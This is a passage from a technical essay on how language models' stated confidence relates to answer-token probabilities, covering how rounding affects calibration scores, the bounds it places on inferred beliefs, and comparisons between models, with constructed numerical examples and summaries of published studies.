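The wording of the prompt also affects the number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that equivalent prompts changed the confidence assigned to the same answers by 4 to 8 points on average. That is more than the 2 points between 70 and 72, so the extra digit may be specific to one wording.

### Better ranking is not a better reading

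Averaging a model's stated confidence over several replies often helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that reason before answering in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. On maths tasks, the AUROC, which measures this ability, rose from 71.3% with one stated confidence to 81.4% with an average of up to eight. In the humanities it rose only from 68.5% to 72.6%. Each reply contained new reasoning, and the average covered only the replies that agreed with the most common answer. The improvement may therefore come largely from averaging over different lines of reasoning rather than from undoing the rounding.

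The AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so halving every stated probability would leave it unchanged. Del and colleagues chose it because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale.

Calibration doesn't always improve along with ranking. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' results, the digit weighting barely changed expected calibration error, which was 0.234 with it and 0.235 without. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence. A similar weighting raised its AUROC on maths from 82.4% to 83.6%, but also raised calibration error from 14.5 to 15.0 points. With their preparatory fine-tuning, the weighting raised the error from 8.6 to 10.1 points. Part of the reason may be that they used only the first digit after the decimal point and took the middle of its interval, so 0.70 counted as 0.75 even when the model was certain to write 0.70.

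Even if the average were better calibrated than the written number, that would not prove it is closer to the model's belief. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a group of answers, writes 90%, and is right about only 70% of them. If its number-token distribution averages 82%, that average predicts the outcomes better than the written 90% but is further from what the model believes. Merdjanovska and colleagues assume that the written number and the average measure the same belief, but they test both only against the right answers.

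Researchers could test this more directly by gradually raising or lowering the internal confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma. The written number should stay at 70 for a while and then jump. If the average of the distribution changed smoothly while the written number stayed at 70, the average would contain finer information about the signal than the written number does.

### Practical obstacles

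The distribution is easier to read when a model writes each number as a single token. *Benford's Curse* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo use tokens of several digits, so a single step can give the probabilities of 70, 75 and 80. If a model writes one digit at a time, computing an exact average requires running it again for each plausible first digit.

Services may also return only part of the distribution. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide to its interface, describes a limit of five alternatives per token. If the list in the first example left out 60, the visible numbers would contribute 66 points to the average, and the missing tenth of the probability could add 0 to 10 more. The average would then lie between 66 and 76, a range as wide as the one from rounding to the nearest ten.

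Once a model has written in its reasoning that the evidence points to 0.19, it will almost certainly repeat 0.19 as its final number, so the distribution at that point shows little beyond the model's ability to copy. In the study of models as judges, asking GPT-4o for even a short explanation first cut the average standard deviation of its scores for single responses from about 10% to 4% of the scale. Sampling whole replies restores the variation, but it takes more compute and mixes different lines of reasoning.

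Many users can't see token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that they "are not supported with reasoning models". *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a forum post from January 2026, describes getting them only with reasoning switched off. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for them. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that a newer interface lacks them, although an older one offers them. Such details change often, but for many commercial models repeated sampling is the only way to estimate the distribution.

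## Do answer-token probabilities measure the same belief?

Suppose the model that wrote "Lisbon, about 70%" gave the token "Lisbon" a probability of 97%. The 97% is the probability that the model writes "Lisbon", and it may differ from the model's confidence that Lisbon's metro opened first. Whether the two match depends on how the researcher computes the token probability and how the developer trained the model.

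### Computing the probability of an answer

If the answer is a single token, the researcher can read its probability directly from the network's output. For an answer of n tokens, y₁ to y_n, after a prompt x, the probabilities multiply:

P(answer) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_(n−1))

Suppose the reply is "Lisbon opened first", and its three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Their product is 0.324. Each further token can only lower the product, so a long reply gets a low probability even if its content is certain. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) corrects for length, as is usual, by taking the n-th root of the product. Here the cube root is 0.69. This length-normalised score is a typical probability per token. It isn't the probability of any event, and the scores of all possible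 replies don't add up to 1.

Neither figure allows for other wordings. The model could also have written "It was Lisbon" or "Lisbon's did". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that such wordings compete for a fixed amount of probability, as "computer" and "PC" do. A model can therefore favor an answer while giving each way of writing it a low probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability lost this way by subtracting the probability of the one wording the researcher counted from the total for all the synonyms. If the loss is smaller than the top answer's lead, it can't change which answer ranks first. But someone who wants to know a degree of belief needs the answer's total probability as well as its rank.

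The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that give the same answer, as Hofweber and colleagues do for assent and dissent. Suppose replies that begin with "Lisbon" have a total probability of 60%, other replies that mean Lisbon have 30%, and replies that mean Milan have 10%. The answer "Lisbon" then has a probability of 90%. Keeling and Street note that infinitely many strings of tokens affirm the same proposition, so nobody can list all the wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample many replies at temperature 1, have another model reduce each to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears. If 18 of 20 replies mean Lisbon, the estimate is 90%.

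### Writing an answer and believing it

Even a perfect total over all wordings of an answer is only the probability that the model will write that answer. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) shows how far this can be from a belief about the world. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks with known chances, such as flipping a coin or picking a card, and ran each prompt five times. Asked to flip a coin, GPT-4.1 answered "heads" every time, with a token probability of almost exactly 100%. When the prompt specified a fair coin, the probability was still 99.9%. For a fair die, it always wrote "4", with a probability of 92%, though the true chance is about 17%. Both models could state the correct odds in ordinary conversation.

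These prompts ask for a choice, so the results don't show that token probabilities mislead on questions of fact. Someone can always call heads without thinking the coin is biased. But a model can evidently be certain what to write while giving the event a 50% probability. It can also give a low token probability to an answer it is sure is correct. Asked for any composite number up to 100, a model could spread its probability evenly over the 74 right answers, giving each about 1.4%.

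Why, then, would anyone expect the two to agree? The reason lies in how models learn to predict text. Suppose that in texts with questions like the one about Lisbon, the answer the model favors follows 70% of the time, and the model can't tell the cases apart any better. If it gives that answer a probability π, its expected score under the usual training objective is

0.7 · ln π + 0.3 · ln(1 − π)

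which is highest at π = 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues build on this idea. A model that gave 70% to answers that were right only 60% of the time could predict text better just by lowering those probabilities, and they argue that training shouldn't leave such an easy gain unused. They expect this to work only if the model can tell which answer it is likely to give before it starts writing. Their experiments, on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, fit the prediction. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They weren't when they reasoned step by step first, and neither were models with further training as assistants.

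That further training, or post-training, can change the target. Suppose the model now earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

which is highest at π = 1. A model that still considers Lisbon 70% likely should therefore learn to write "Lisbon" every time. Real post-training rewards many other things and rarely reaches this extreme, but the calculation removes the apparent contradiction in the example. A token probability of 97% and a stated probability of 70% could both come from a belief of 70%.

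### Asking whether the answer is true

Anthropic researchers tried early on to get from the probability that a model writes an answer to the probability that the answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) first showed that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options of multiple-choice questions. Because the options had letters, the probability of an answer was not split among different wordings of it. For open questions, the researchers had the model answer, then put its answer into a new prompt as a "proposed answer" with two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model gives to the option "True" is called P(True).

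P(True), like a stated probability, comes from asking the model whether the answer is right. But it's read directly from the network's output, as an answer-token probability is, so the model has no number to round. It's therefore fairer to compare a stated 70% with P(True) than with the probability of "Lisbon."

When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, the largest model (52 billion parameters) was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question also helped it judge one of them, more so for short answers than long ones. These were base models from 2022. In a brief test of models with post-training, the same team found that answer probabilities were badly calibrated, but dividing the raw token scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions.

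### Measuring from the range

Most comparisons subtract the stated probability from the token figure. For Lisbon, that gives 97 − 70, or 27 points. But if the model rounds to the nearest ten, "70%" means anything from 65% to 75%, and part of the difference may be rounding. A better measure is the distance from the token figure t to the nearest end of the consistent range [L, U]:

distance = max(0, L − t, t − U)

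A probability of 97% is 22 points above the top of the range from 65% to 75%. Rounding can account for 5 of the 27 points between 70% and 97%, and something else must account for the other 22.

The result depends heavily on which token figure goes in. These are the four from the constructed example above, for the reply "Lisbon opened first" with a stated 70%:

| Token figure | Value | Distance from 65–75% |
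|---|---|---|
| Product of the three tokens | 32% | 33 points |
| First token alone | 60% | 5 points |
| Length-normalised score | 69% | 0 |
| All wordings of the answer | 90% | 15 points |

The figure that fits best isn't a probability of anything, so a small distance doesn't show that the researcher chose the right measure. Rescaling matters as much as the choice of measure. If Lisbon and Milan are the only two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 97% into 80%, which reduces the distance from the stated 75% from 22 points to 5.

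A distance of zero means only that the same belief could have produced both figures. Coarser rounding makes a zero distance easier to get. If a model writes only 80% or 100%, whichever is nearer, then 80% covers every belief from 0 to 90%, and only a token probability above 90% falls outside that range. A large distance doesn't prove that the model has two beliefs either. A model that says a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but writes "heads" with 99.9% probability, is about 45 points outside the range from 45% to 55%, even though nothing is wrong with its belief about the coin.

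### The same answer in different contexts

The token score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang raised the average token score of unchanged answers from 0.149 to 0.732 by changing that text. Their experiment tested whether such choices determine which kind of confidence looks better, stated or token-based. They used five models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Each model gave its answer and a stated probability in one reply, and the researchers compared that probability with the length-normalised score of the same answer after different prompts.

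If an answer with a stated 70% had those two average scores, its token score would be 50 points outside the range of 65% to 75% after a bare question and inside it after the original prompt. The prompt also changed how the token score ranked the answers. After a bare question, its average AUROC was 0.568, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, while the stated probability's was 0.702. After the original prompt, the token score's average rose to 0.757, higher than the stated probability's. Counting only clear reversals, the prompt changed which measure did better in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC and in 8 by expected calibration error.

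Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed the stated probability's lead in AUROC. It also matters which string the researcher scores. When Kim and Kang scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer, the average token score fell by 46 points after the original prompt but by only 5 after the bare question. Using the first token alone instead of the length-normalised score changed the gap in calibration error by 5 to 6 points. With lettered options, the context mattered much less for four of the five models.

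Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. If a model will use the score to decide whether to give an answer, they recommend reading the score after the prompt that produced that answer. This seems right here too, because the token probability after that prompt belongs to the same event as the stated 70%. But a request for a short guess changes token probabilities a lot, which would be surprising if they showed belief directly.

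### Is the stated number a rounded copy?

On one view, the token probability is the model's real degree of belief, and the stated probability is an imperfect report of it. If rounding is the only source of error, the two should rise and fall together and never differ by much.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested how closely a model's stated confidence tracks the probability it assigns to its answer. They used 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and eight tasks with fixed options. For each answer, they measured the chosen option's share of the total probability given to the available options, and asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. When they averaged both measures within each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation across combinations was 0.48. Among individual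 answers, which are what a user cares about, the average correlation was only 0.135.

Rounding alone is very unlikely to produce a figure that low. Suppose the token probabilities are spread evenly, and the model reports just two values, the higher one for the share s of answers with the highest token probabilities. The correlation is then

√(3s(1 − s))

If reports are split evenly between two values, the coarsest scale possible, the correlation is still 0.87. It falls to 0.135 only if one of the two values makes up more than 99% of the reports. Real token probabilities aren't spread evenly, and in post-trained models many are near 100%, which can lower the correlation further. Some of the models also used very few values. Still, the sizes of the differences also suggest that rounding explains only part of the mismatch. The two measures differed by an average of 24 points for base models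 and 27 for post-trained ones. If these are averages per answer, rounding to the nearest whole number on the 0–10 scale explains at most 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy instead of the option probabilities on two tasks with free-form answers. They sampled five replies, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the probability was spread over the groups. The more the replies disagree, the higher the entropy. Stated confidence was also related to this measure, but the strength of the relation varied by model and was greater for trivia than for questions about a conversation.

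The paper describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to the user. Models that spread their ratings more widely tended to show higher correlations with the token probabilities, as we would expect if a narrow set of values hides real differences. But a wider spread also went with larger distances from those probabilities. Lost detail also can't explain everything, because some influences affected only the stated number. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant text in the prompt all raised stated confidence while weakening its relation to the token probabilities. Telling the model to report its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

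### Is the stated number the better guide?

The opposite position is that post-training distorts the token probabilities, while the stated probability answers the question the user asked. Kim and Kang cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that stated scores were better calibrated than sampled answer probabilities. The reward calculation above gives a reason to expect this result, since the reward pushes the token probability towards 100% and does not affect the stated probability.

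Post-training doesn't leave it alone in practice. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. Averaged over the six, expected calibration error in percentage points was:

| Measure | Base model | Post-trained model in chat format |
|---|---|---|
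| Answer-token probability | 6 | 22 |
| P(True) | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Stated phrase | 34 | 50 |

Every measure got worse. The last three rows look worse than they would in ordinary use because the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, as if the model had chosen it. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that says 80% each time has an error of 55 points. The token probabilities avoid this problem because they add up to 100% across the four options. Comparisons between columns are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows.

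The same researchers then presented identical answers either as the model's own or as the user's. Presenting them as the model's own raised the average stated percentage by 18 points and P(True) by 16. So an answer's attributed source can change the stated percentage more than rounding to tens does. Kim and Kang also found that when they supplied the answers, stated confidence was fairly insensitive to truth. A right answer got only 5.6 points more than another model's plausible wrong one. In 46% of pairs the two got the same number, which rounding could explain. In 22% the wrong answer got the higher number. Rounding to the nearest value can turn a small difference into a tie but can't reverse it, so in those cases the model either believed the wrong answer more or reported its belief badly.

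Tao and colleagues judged post-training more favorably. They tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice set and found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3 were better calibrated than the base versions and better at separating right from wrong answers, whether confidence was measured by token probability, stated number or hedging words. The conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may be partly a matter of definition. Tao and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the whole generated response, which included some reasoning, so their token score reflects how predictable the text was more than the choice of an option. Across the 80 models, the hedging words in the reply, as rated by another model, did better than either numerical measure. This fits the view that a model's statements about its confidence are useful, but it doesn't favor stating that confidence as a number.

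The case for stated probabilities is strongest for models that reason before they answer. Their final answer, like their final number, mostly repeats what the reasoning already concluded, so the answer's token probability shows little about whether the reasoning was correct.

Developers can also train the stated number directly, as Wang and colleagues did in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026). Before calibration training, the model stated high confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Afterward, most of its errors came with low confidence. The researchers conclude that the signal was already in the network and that training improved how the model put it into words. If so, the quality of the stated probability depends partly on the developer's choices.

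### Correctness or commitment?

A third position is that the stated probability and the answer-token probability measure different things. If so, each should predict some outcomes better than the other does, even after controlling for what they share. Two noisy measurements of one belief could also correlate weakly, but then we wouldn't expect each to be better at predicting different outcomes.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a two-stage experiment modelled on studies of rats. In the first stage, a model answered a question and separately rated its confidence, knowing nothing of what came next. In the second, it saw its answer again and had to either commit, which meant showing the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain. The model's rating and its token probability could thus compete at predicting two outcomes for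 the same question, whether the answer was right and whether the model would stand by it. (The researcher first rescaled the token probabilities with a temperature, which leaves the choice of answer unchanged.)

Four models that answer without reasoning first, including GPT-4o, took two multiple-choice tests. The token probability predicted correctness better than ratings on a ten-step scale did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. The ratings predicted commitment better than correctness, by a median of 0.13, while the token probability predicted both about equally well.

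Rounding can't easily explain this pattern. It should make the ratings worse at predicting both outcomes, so it may be part of the reason they predict correctness less well than the token probabilities do, but it wouldn't make them better at predicting commitment. Another possible explanation is that a model commits whenever its rating would be above some threshold. The rating would then predict commitment well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything that a linear relation with the token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. When the same adjustment was made in reverse, what remained of the token probability still predicted both commitment (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

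The activity inside Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. A simple classifier reading the activity right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran then isolated the part of the internal confidence signal that was specific to the ratings rather than the token probabilities. Shifting the network's activity along that part towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. The part specific to token probabilities also had an effect, so the decision to commit to an answer seems to depend on both.

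In four reasoning models, the ratings again predicted commitment better than correctness, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. But the token probability was no longer consistently better than the ratings at predicting correctness. The ratings did better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure the token probability.

The design has a weakness because the rating and the decision to commit both come from showing the model its answer and asking about it, whereas the token probability comes from when the model chooses its answer. The rating and the decision may agree partly because they are collected in the same way. Removing only a linear relation could also leave some shared information in the ratings, although leftover information about correctness should have pushed their AUROC above 0.5.

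The token probability predicts outcomes better than the stated probability, but that doesn't make it closer to the model's belief. The same was true of the average of the number-token distribution. A person who sincerely believes something false will rate it highly and stand by it. If a belief is whatever guides action, as it is for the bookmaker, the stated probability comes closer to it in these experiments, but if it is the state that best reflects the model's evidence, the token probability comes closer, at least in models that don't reason first. Kumaran accepts that a confidence report needn't be accurate to count as confidence, and calls the ratings a readout of "commit-readiness". A model's readiness to commit can also reflect caution or eagerness unrelated to the question, so it isn't a pure measure of belief either.

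Both numbers may miss information in the network. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one linear formula to the internal activity of a small Qwen base model to predict how often it would get a question right, and another to predict the confidence it would state. The first formula's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. The two formulas relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. This is limited evidence that the signals are separate, because the researchers used different prompts for the two, and formulas fitted in thousands of dimensions can look unrelated even when their predictions overlap. But if the accuracy signal holds up in larger models, it may be a better guide to how likely the answer is to be right than either the 97% or the 70%.

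The 22 points outside the range therefore don't measure how much confidence the model that wrote "Lisbon, about 70%" is hiding. A gap of that size is unsurprising in a post-trained assistant, though it would be puzzling in a base model giving a one-word answer, where both numbers should track the chance of being right. It would be a mistake to move the estimate of the assistant's belief from 70% towards 97% without first checking, on similar questions, how often answers with that token probability are right and how the model acts on them.

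## How does rounding change calibration scores, comparisons and decisions?

Researchers who want to know how far to trust a model's stated probabilities usually compute its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between accuracy and stated probability across bins. The formula for N answers is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − stated probability_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and a score of 0 is perfect.

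The choice of bins can change the score. Suppose half the answers in a bin are marked 62 and half are marked 68, and 70% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. The average stated probability and the accuracy are both 65%, so the bin's gap is zero. In separate bins, each group has a gap of 8 points. Splitting a bin can raise the score but never lower it, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. For the same GPT-5.2 answers to knowledge questions, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten equally wide bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. For Llama 4 Maverick, the ten-bin scores were 0.115 with equal widths and 0.078 with equal numbers. GPT-5.2 does better by either method, but a reader who took its 0.082 from one paper and Maverick's 0.078 from another would conclude that Maverick does better.

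*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. When a model writes only about twenty different values, grouping the answers by stated value is simpler.

### From stated probability to belief

As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a score for stated confidence mixes two questions: whether the model knows that it is uncertain, and whether its words express that accurately. Consistent ranges can partly separate them. Take all the answers with the same report, and let [L, U] be the consistent range and a the accuracy. If every belief lies in the range, the average belief does too, so

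max(0, L − a, a − U) ≤ |average belief − a| ≤ max(|L − a|, |U − a|)

The smallest possible gap is the distance from the accuracy to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the accuracy is inside it. The largest is the distance to the farther end.

GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers to which it assigned a 95% probability. If it rounds to the nearest five, its average belief for those answers is between 92.5% and 97.5%, which is 7.5 to 12.5 points too high. The next table repeats this calculation for the probability each model reported most often in Dai and Wang's experiment. It assumes the experiment's accuracy figures are correct, although they are somewhat doubtful.

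| Model | Commonest report | Accuracy | Gap at face value | Gap with grain 5 | Gap with grain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 85% | 10 | 7.5–12.5 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 79% | 11 | 8.5–13.5 | 6–16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 83% | 12 | 9.5–14.5 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 76% | 14 | 11.5–16.5 | 9–19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 79% | 21 | 18.5–21 | 16–21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 71% | 29 | 26.5–29 | 24–29 |

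Two cells are empty because rounding to tens can't produce a 95. Rounding to fives accounts for at most 2.5 points of GPT-5.2's 10-point gap. Rounding can only make Gemini's 21-point gap look larger than it is, because a belief reported as 100 can't be higher than 100. Even rounding to tens accounts for at most 5 of those 21 points.

All these figures assume that the reports are rounded beliefs. If GPT-5.2 picks the nearest value from a menu, 95 could stand for a belief of 85% only if the next value down were 75 or lower. The model also writes 90, which rules this out. But it might write 95 whenever its confidence is above about 75%. The average belief behind the 95s could then be 85%, and the beliefs could be perfectly calibrated. With no assumption about the reporting rule, the gap between average belief and accuracy could be anything from 0 to 85 points. So either the model's beliefs are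 too high or its reporting rule is much cruder than rounding, and calibration data alone can't show which. Either way, the 95 is 10 points too high for a user who takes it literally.

### The bounds for a whole record

To bound the total, we weight the smallest and largest gaps by each group's share of the answers and add them up. Here is a constructed record of 1,000 answers from a model that rounds to tens:

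| Report | Answers | Accuracy | Range of beliefs | Gap at face value | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 58% | 55–65 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 70 | 500 | 70% | 65–75 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 90 | 300 | 80% | 85–95 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| All (weighted) | 1,000 | 70.6% | 69–79 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 8.4 |

The usual calculation gives an ECE of 3.4 points, but the average beliefs in the three groups could be off by 1.5 to 8.4 points overall. When each range extends equally far on both sides of the report, the upper bound is the usual ECE plus half the grain. A model that rounds to tens and has an ECE of 0 could therefore have beliefs 5 points off in every group.

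These bounds apply to the average belief in each group, and individual beliefs can be further off. Half of the beliefs rounded to 70% might be 66%, with 90% of those answers right, and the other half 74%, with 50% right. The average belief and the accuracy would both be 70%, yet every belief would be off by 24 points. If we could score each belief separately, the lower bound of 1.5 would still hold, because splitting groups never lowers the score, but the upper bound of 8.4 would not.

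### Why more answers don't narrow the range

Rounding errors do not necessarily average out over many answers. Molinari (2020) shows in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that if researchers know only a range for each value, the average can be anywhere from the average of the lower ends to the average of the upper ends. In the constructed record, that range is 69% to 79%. A million answers in the same proportions would give the same 10-point range.

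Rounding errors average out if beliefs are spread evenly over each range and the errors are independent. The standard deviation of one rounding error is then 10/√12, or about 2.9 points, and the average over 1,000 answers is typically off by about 0.1 points. Without these assumptions, the average belief could be anywhere in a 10-point range.

The assumption can easily fail. Giustinelli and colleagues note that rounding errors have a different structure from those in the classical model of measurement error, which treats errors as noise unrelated to the true value. A model that rounds to tens reports a belief of 66% as 70%, so if it has that belief about a thousand similar questions, all thousand answers are 4 points too high. Less extreme clustering leaves a smaller bias. If beliefs become steadily more common between 65% and 75%, and are twice as common at the top as at the bottom, the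 average belief behind a 70 is about 70.6%, however many answers there are.

Unlike the uncertainty from rounding, sampling error shrinks with more data. Dai and Wang's counts imply that GPT-5.2 gave about 1,320 answers a confidence of 95%. An accuracy of 85% on that many answers has a standard error of about 1 point, so a 95% margin of error adds roughly 2 points at each end, and the gap of 7.5 to 12.5 points becomes about 5.5 to 14.5. Four times as many answers would halve that margin but would not narrow the original range. Beresteanu and Molinari (2008), in *Asymptotic Properties for a Class of Partially Identified Models*, prove more generally that as the sample grows, the estimate approaches the whole range and not a single point within it.

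Researchers can use a slightly smaller margin if they only want to cover the true gap rather than the whole range, as Imbens and Manski (2004) show in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. The true gap can't be at both ends of the range at once, so when the range is wide compared with the sampling error, only an error at one end matters. The margin here would be about 1.6 points instead of 1.9.

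### Which of two models is more confident?

If one model outputs 70%, rounded to the nearest ten, and another outputs 75%, rounded to the nearest five, the first model's belief is between 65% and 75% and the second's is between 72.5% and 77.5%. The second model's belief could be anywhere from 2.5 points lower to 12.5 points higher than the first's, so we can't tell which model is more confident.

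If a model never gives a lower report for a higher belief, a belief it reports as 80 is higher than one it reports as 70, however coarsely it rounds. This doesn't hold between two models, because they can have different reporting rules.

The comparison becomes informative again if we assume that each belief is equally likely to be anywhere in its range and that the two are independent. The first model is then more confident only if both beliefs lie between 72.5% and 75% and the first is higher, which has a probability of ¼ · ½ · ½, or about 6%. A reader can therefore conclude that the second model is probably more confident, but can't rule out the opposite.

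A common shortcut is to compare the midpoints of the ranges. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes this convention for two estimates of the same probability, 30–60% and 20–70%, which both have a midpoint of 45%. For symmetric rounding ranges, the midpoint is the number the model wrote, so comparing midpoints ignores the rounding.

The same reasoning applies to calibration. At face value, the gaps for the six models in the table run from 10 points for GPT-5.2 to 29 for Qwen3-30B. If all six round to fives, the ranges for GPT-5.2, the two Llama models and Qwen3-235B all overlap, so we can't tell which of the four has the most overconfident beliefs behind its most common report. Gemini's gap is larger than all of theirs, and Qwen3-30B's is larger still. If Scout rounds to tens, its range overlaps with Gemini's as well. A company choosing a model for the probabilities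 it states can still compare ordinary calibration scores, as long as the bins are the same.

### Regressions with ranges

A researcher may want to know whether adding a relevant document to the prompt makes a model more confident. Suppose the model answers 70% on 500 questions without a document and 80% on 500 similar questions with one. If it rounds to tens, its average belief is between 65% and 75% without the document and between 75% and 85% with it, so the document's effect could be anything from 0 to 20 points. If it rounds to fives, the effect is between 5 and 15 points, so we know it is positive.

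This is a regression with one yes/no predictor. The intercept is the average belief without the document, and the slope is the document's effect. The range of possible effects depends on the intercept. If the intercept is 75%, the effect is between 0 and 10 points, and if it is 65%, the effect is between 10 and 20. Treating the two ranges separately would allow impossible pairs, such as an intercept of 75% with an effect of 20 points. Beresteanu and Molinari therefore estimate the whole set of possible pairs and provide tests for it.

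Beliefs can also be the predictor. How often is a model right when its belief is 80%? The constructed record has no reports of 80, but Manski and Tamer (2002), in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, provide a way to get bounds. Besides correct ranges, it requires that accuracy never falls as belief rises. Answers with a belief of 80% are then at least as accurate as those marked 70, whose beliefs are all lower, and at most as accurate as those marked 90, whose beliefs are all higher. Their accuracy is between 70% and 80%. For any belief v,

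highest accuracy among groups with U ≤ v ≤ accuracy at v ≤ lowest accuracy among groups with L ≥ v

The bounds on accuracy for a belief of exactly 70% are wider, 58% to 80%, even though the record contains 500 reports of 70. The 70% accuracy of those reports is an average over beliefs from 65% to 75%, so it doesn't determine the accuracy at any single belief in that range.

The method also assumes that, once we know the belief, the width of the range carries no further information about accuracy. Molinari warns that this assumption is not harmless. It holds if the model always rounds in the same way, because the belief then determines the range. It could fail if the model rounds more coarsely on unfamiliar subjects and is also more often wrong about them at the same level of belief.

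When rounding makes one measure too imprecise, it is sometimes better to use another, such as an average over an interval. Asher, Novosad and Rafkin (2018), in *Partial Identification of Expectations with Interval Data*, used coarse data on education to study how parents' position in society affects their children's. A standard measure, the correlation between parents' and children's ranks, could become uninformative after allowing for the coarseness, while measures that average over an interval had tight bounds. In the constructed record, the accuracy at a belief of exactly 70% could be anywhere within a 22-point range, but the average accuracy for beliefs between 65% and 75% is 70%.

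### Testing whether beliefs are right on average

Economists say that people have rational expectations if their expectations use all the information they have and don't differ systematically from what happens. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2020) develops a test for situations in which researchers can't match each person's expectation with that person's outcome, and extends it to rounded answers. For yes/no events, the extended test checks only whether the share of events that happened lies between the average lower end and the average upper end of the ranges that the rounded answers could represent.

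The constructed record passes the overall test, since 70.6% of the answers are right and the average belief is between 69% and 79%. But the answers marked 90 are right only 80% of the time, which is 5 points below the bottom of their range and, with 300 answers, slightly more than two standard errors. The overall test misses this because the other groups are far enough above the bottoms of their ranges to offset the shortfall. Researchers can usually match each of a model's answers with its outcome, so they can test each reported probability separately.

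An evaluator could also ignore the rounding ranges and test whether exactly 70% of the answers marked 70 are right. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues show that, with enough data, this kind of test rejects rational expectations if the reported beliefs contain any error, however small. For example, a model might always have a belief of 66%, be right 66% of the time and write 70. After about 560 answers, its accuracy would be two standard errors below 70%, even though it would still be within the range from 65% to 75%.

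For amounts such as earnings, the test has further conditions, which roughly require outcomes to be more spread out than expectations. They can reveal errors that comparing averages misses. In an American survey, household heads' earnings expectations were about right on average, but the full test rejected rational expectations at the 1% level. For yes/no events, the further conditions hold automatically once the averages match, so they add nothing to a test of stated probabilities.

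A failed test doesn't always mean the beliefs were unreasonable. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues discuss shocks that affect everyone at once. If a model makes 500 forecasts about companies and an unexpected recession follows, the share of events that happen can fall well outside the range even if every forecast was reasonable given the available information. Because of the shared shock, the 500 outcomes provide much less evidence than 500 independent ones would.

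### Deciding near a threshold

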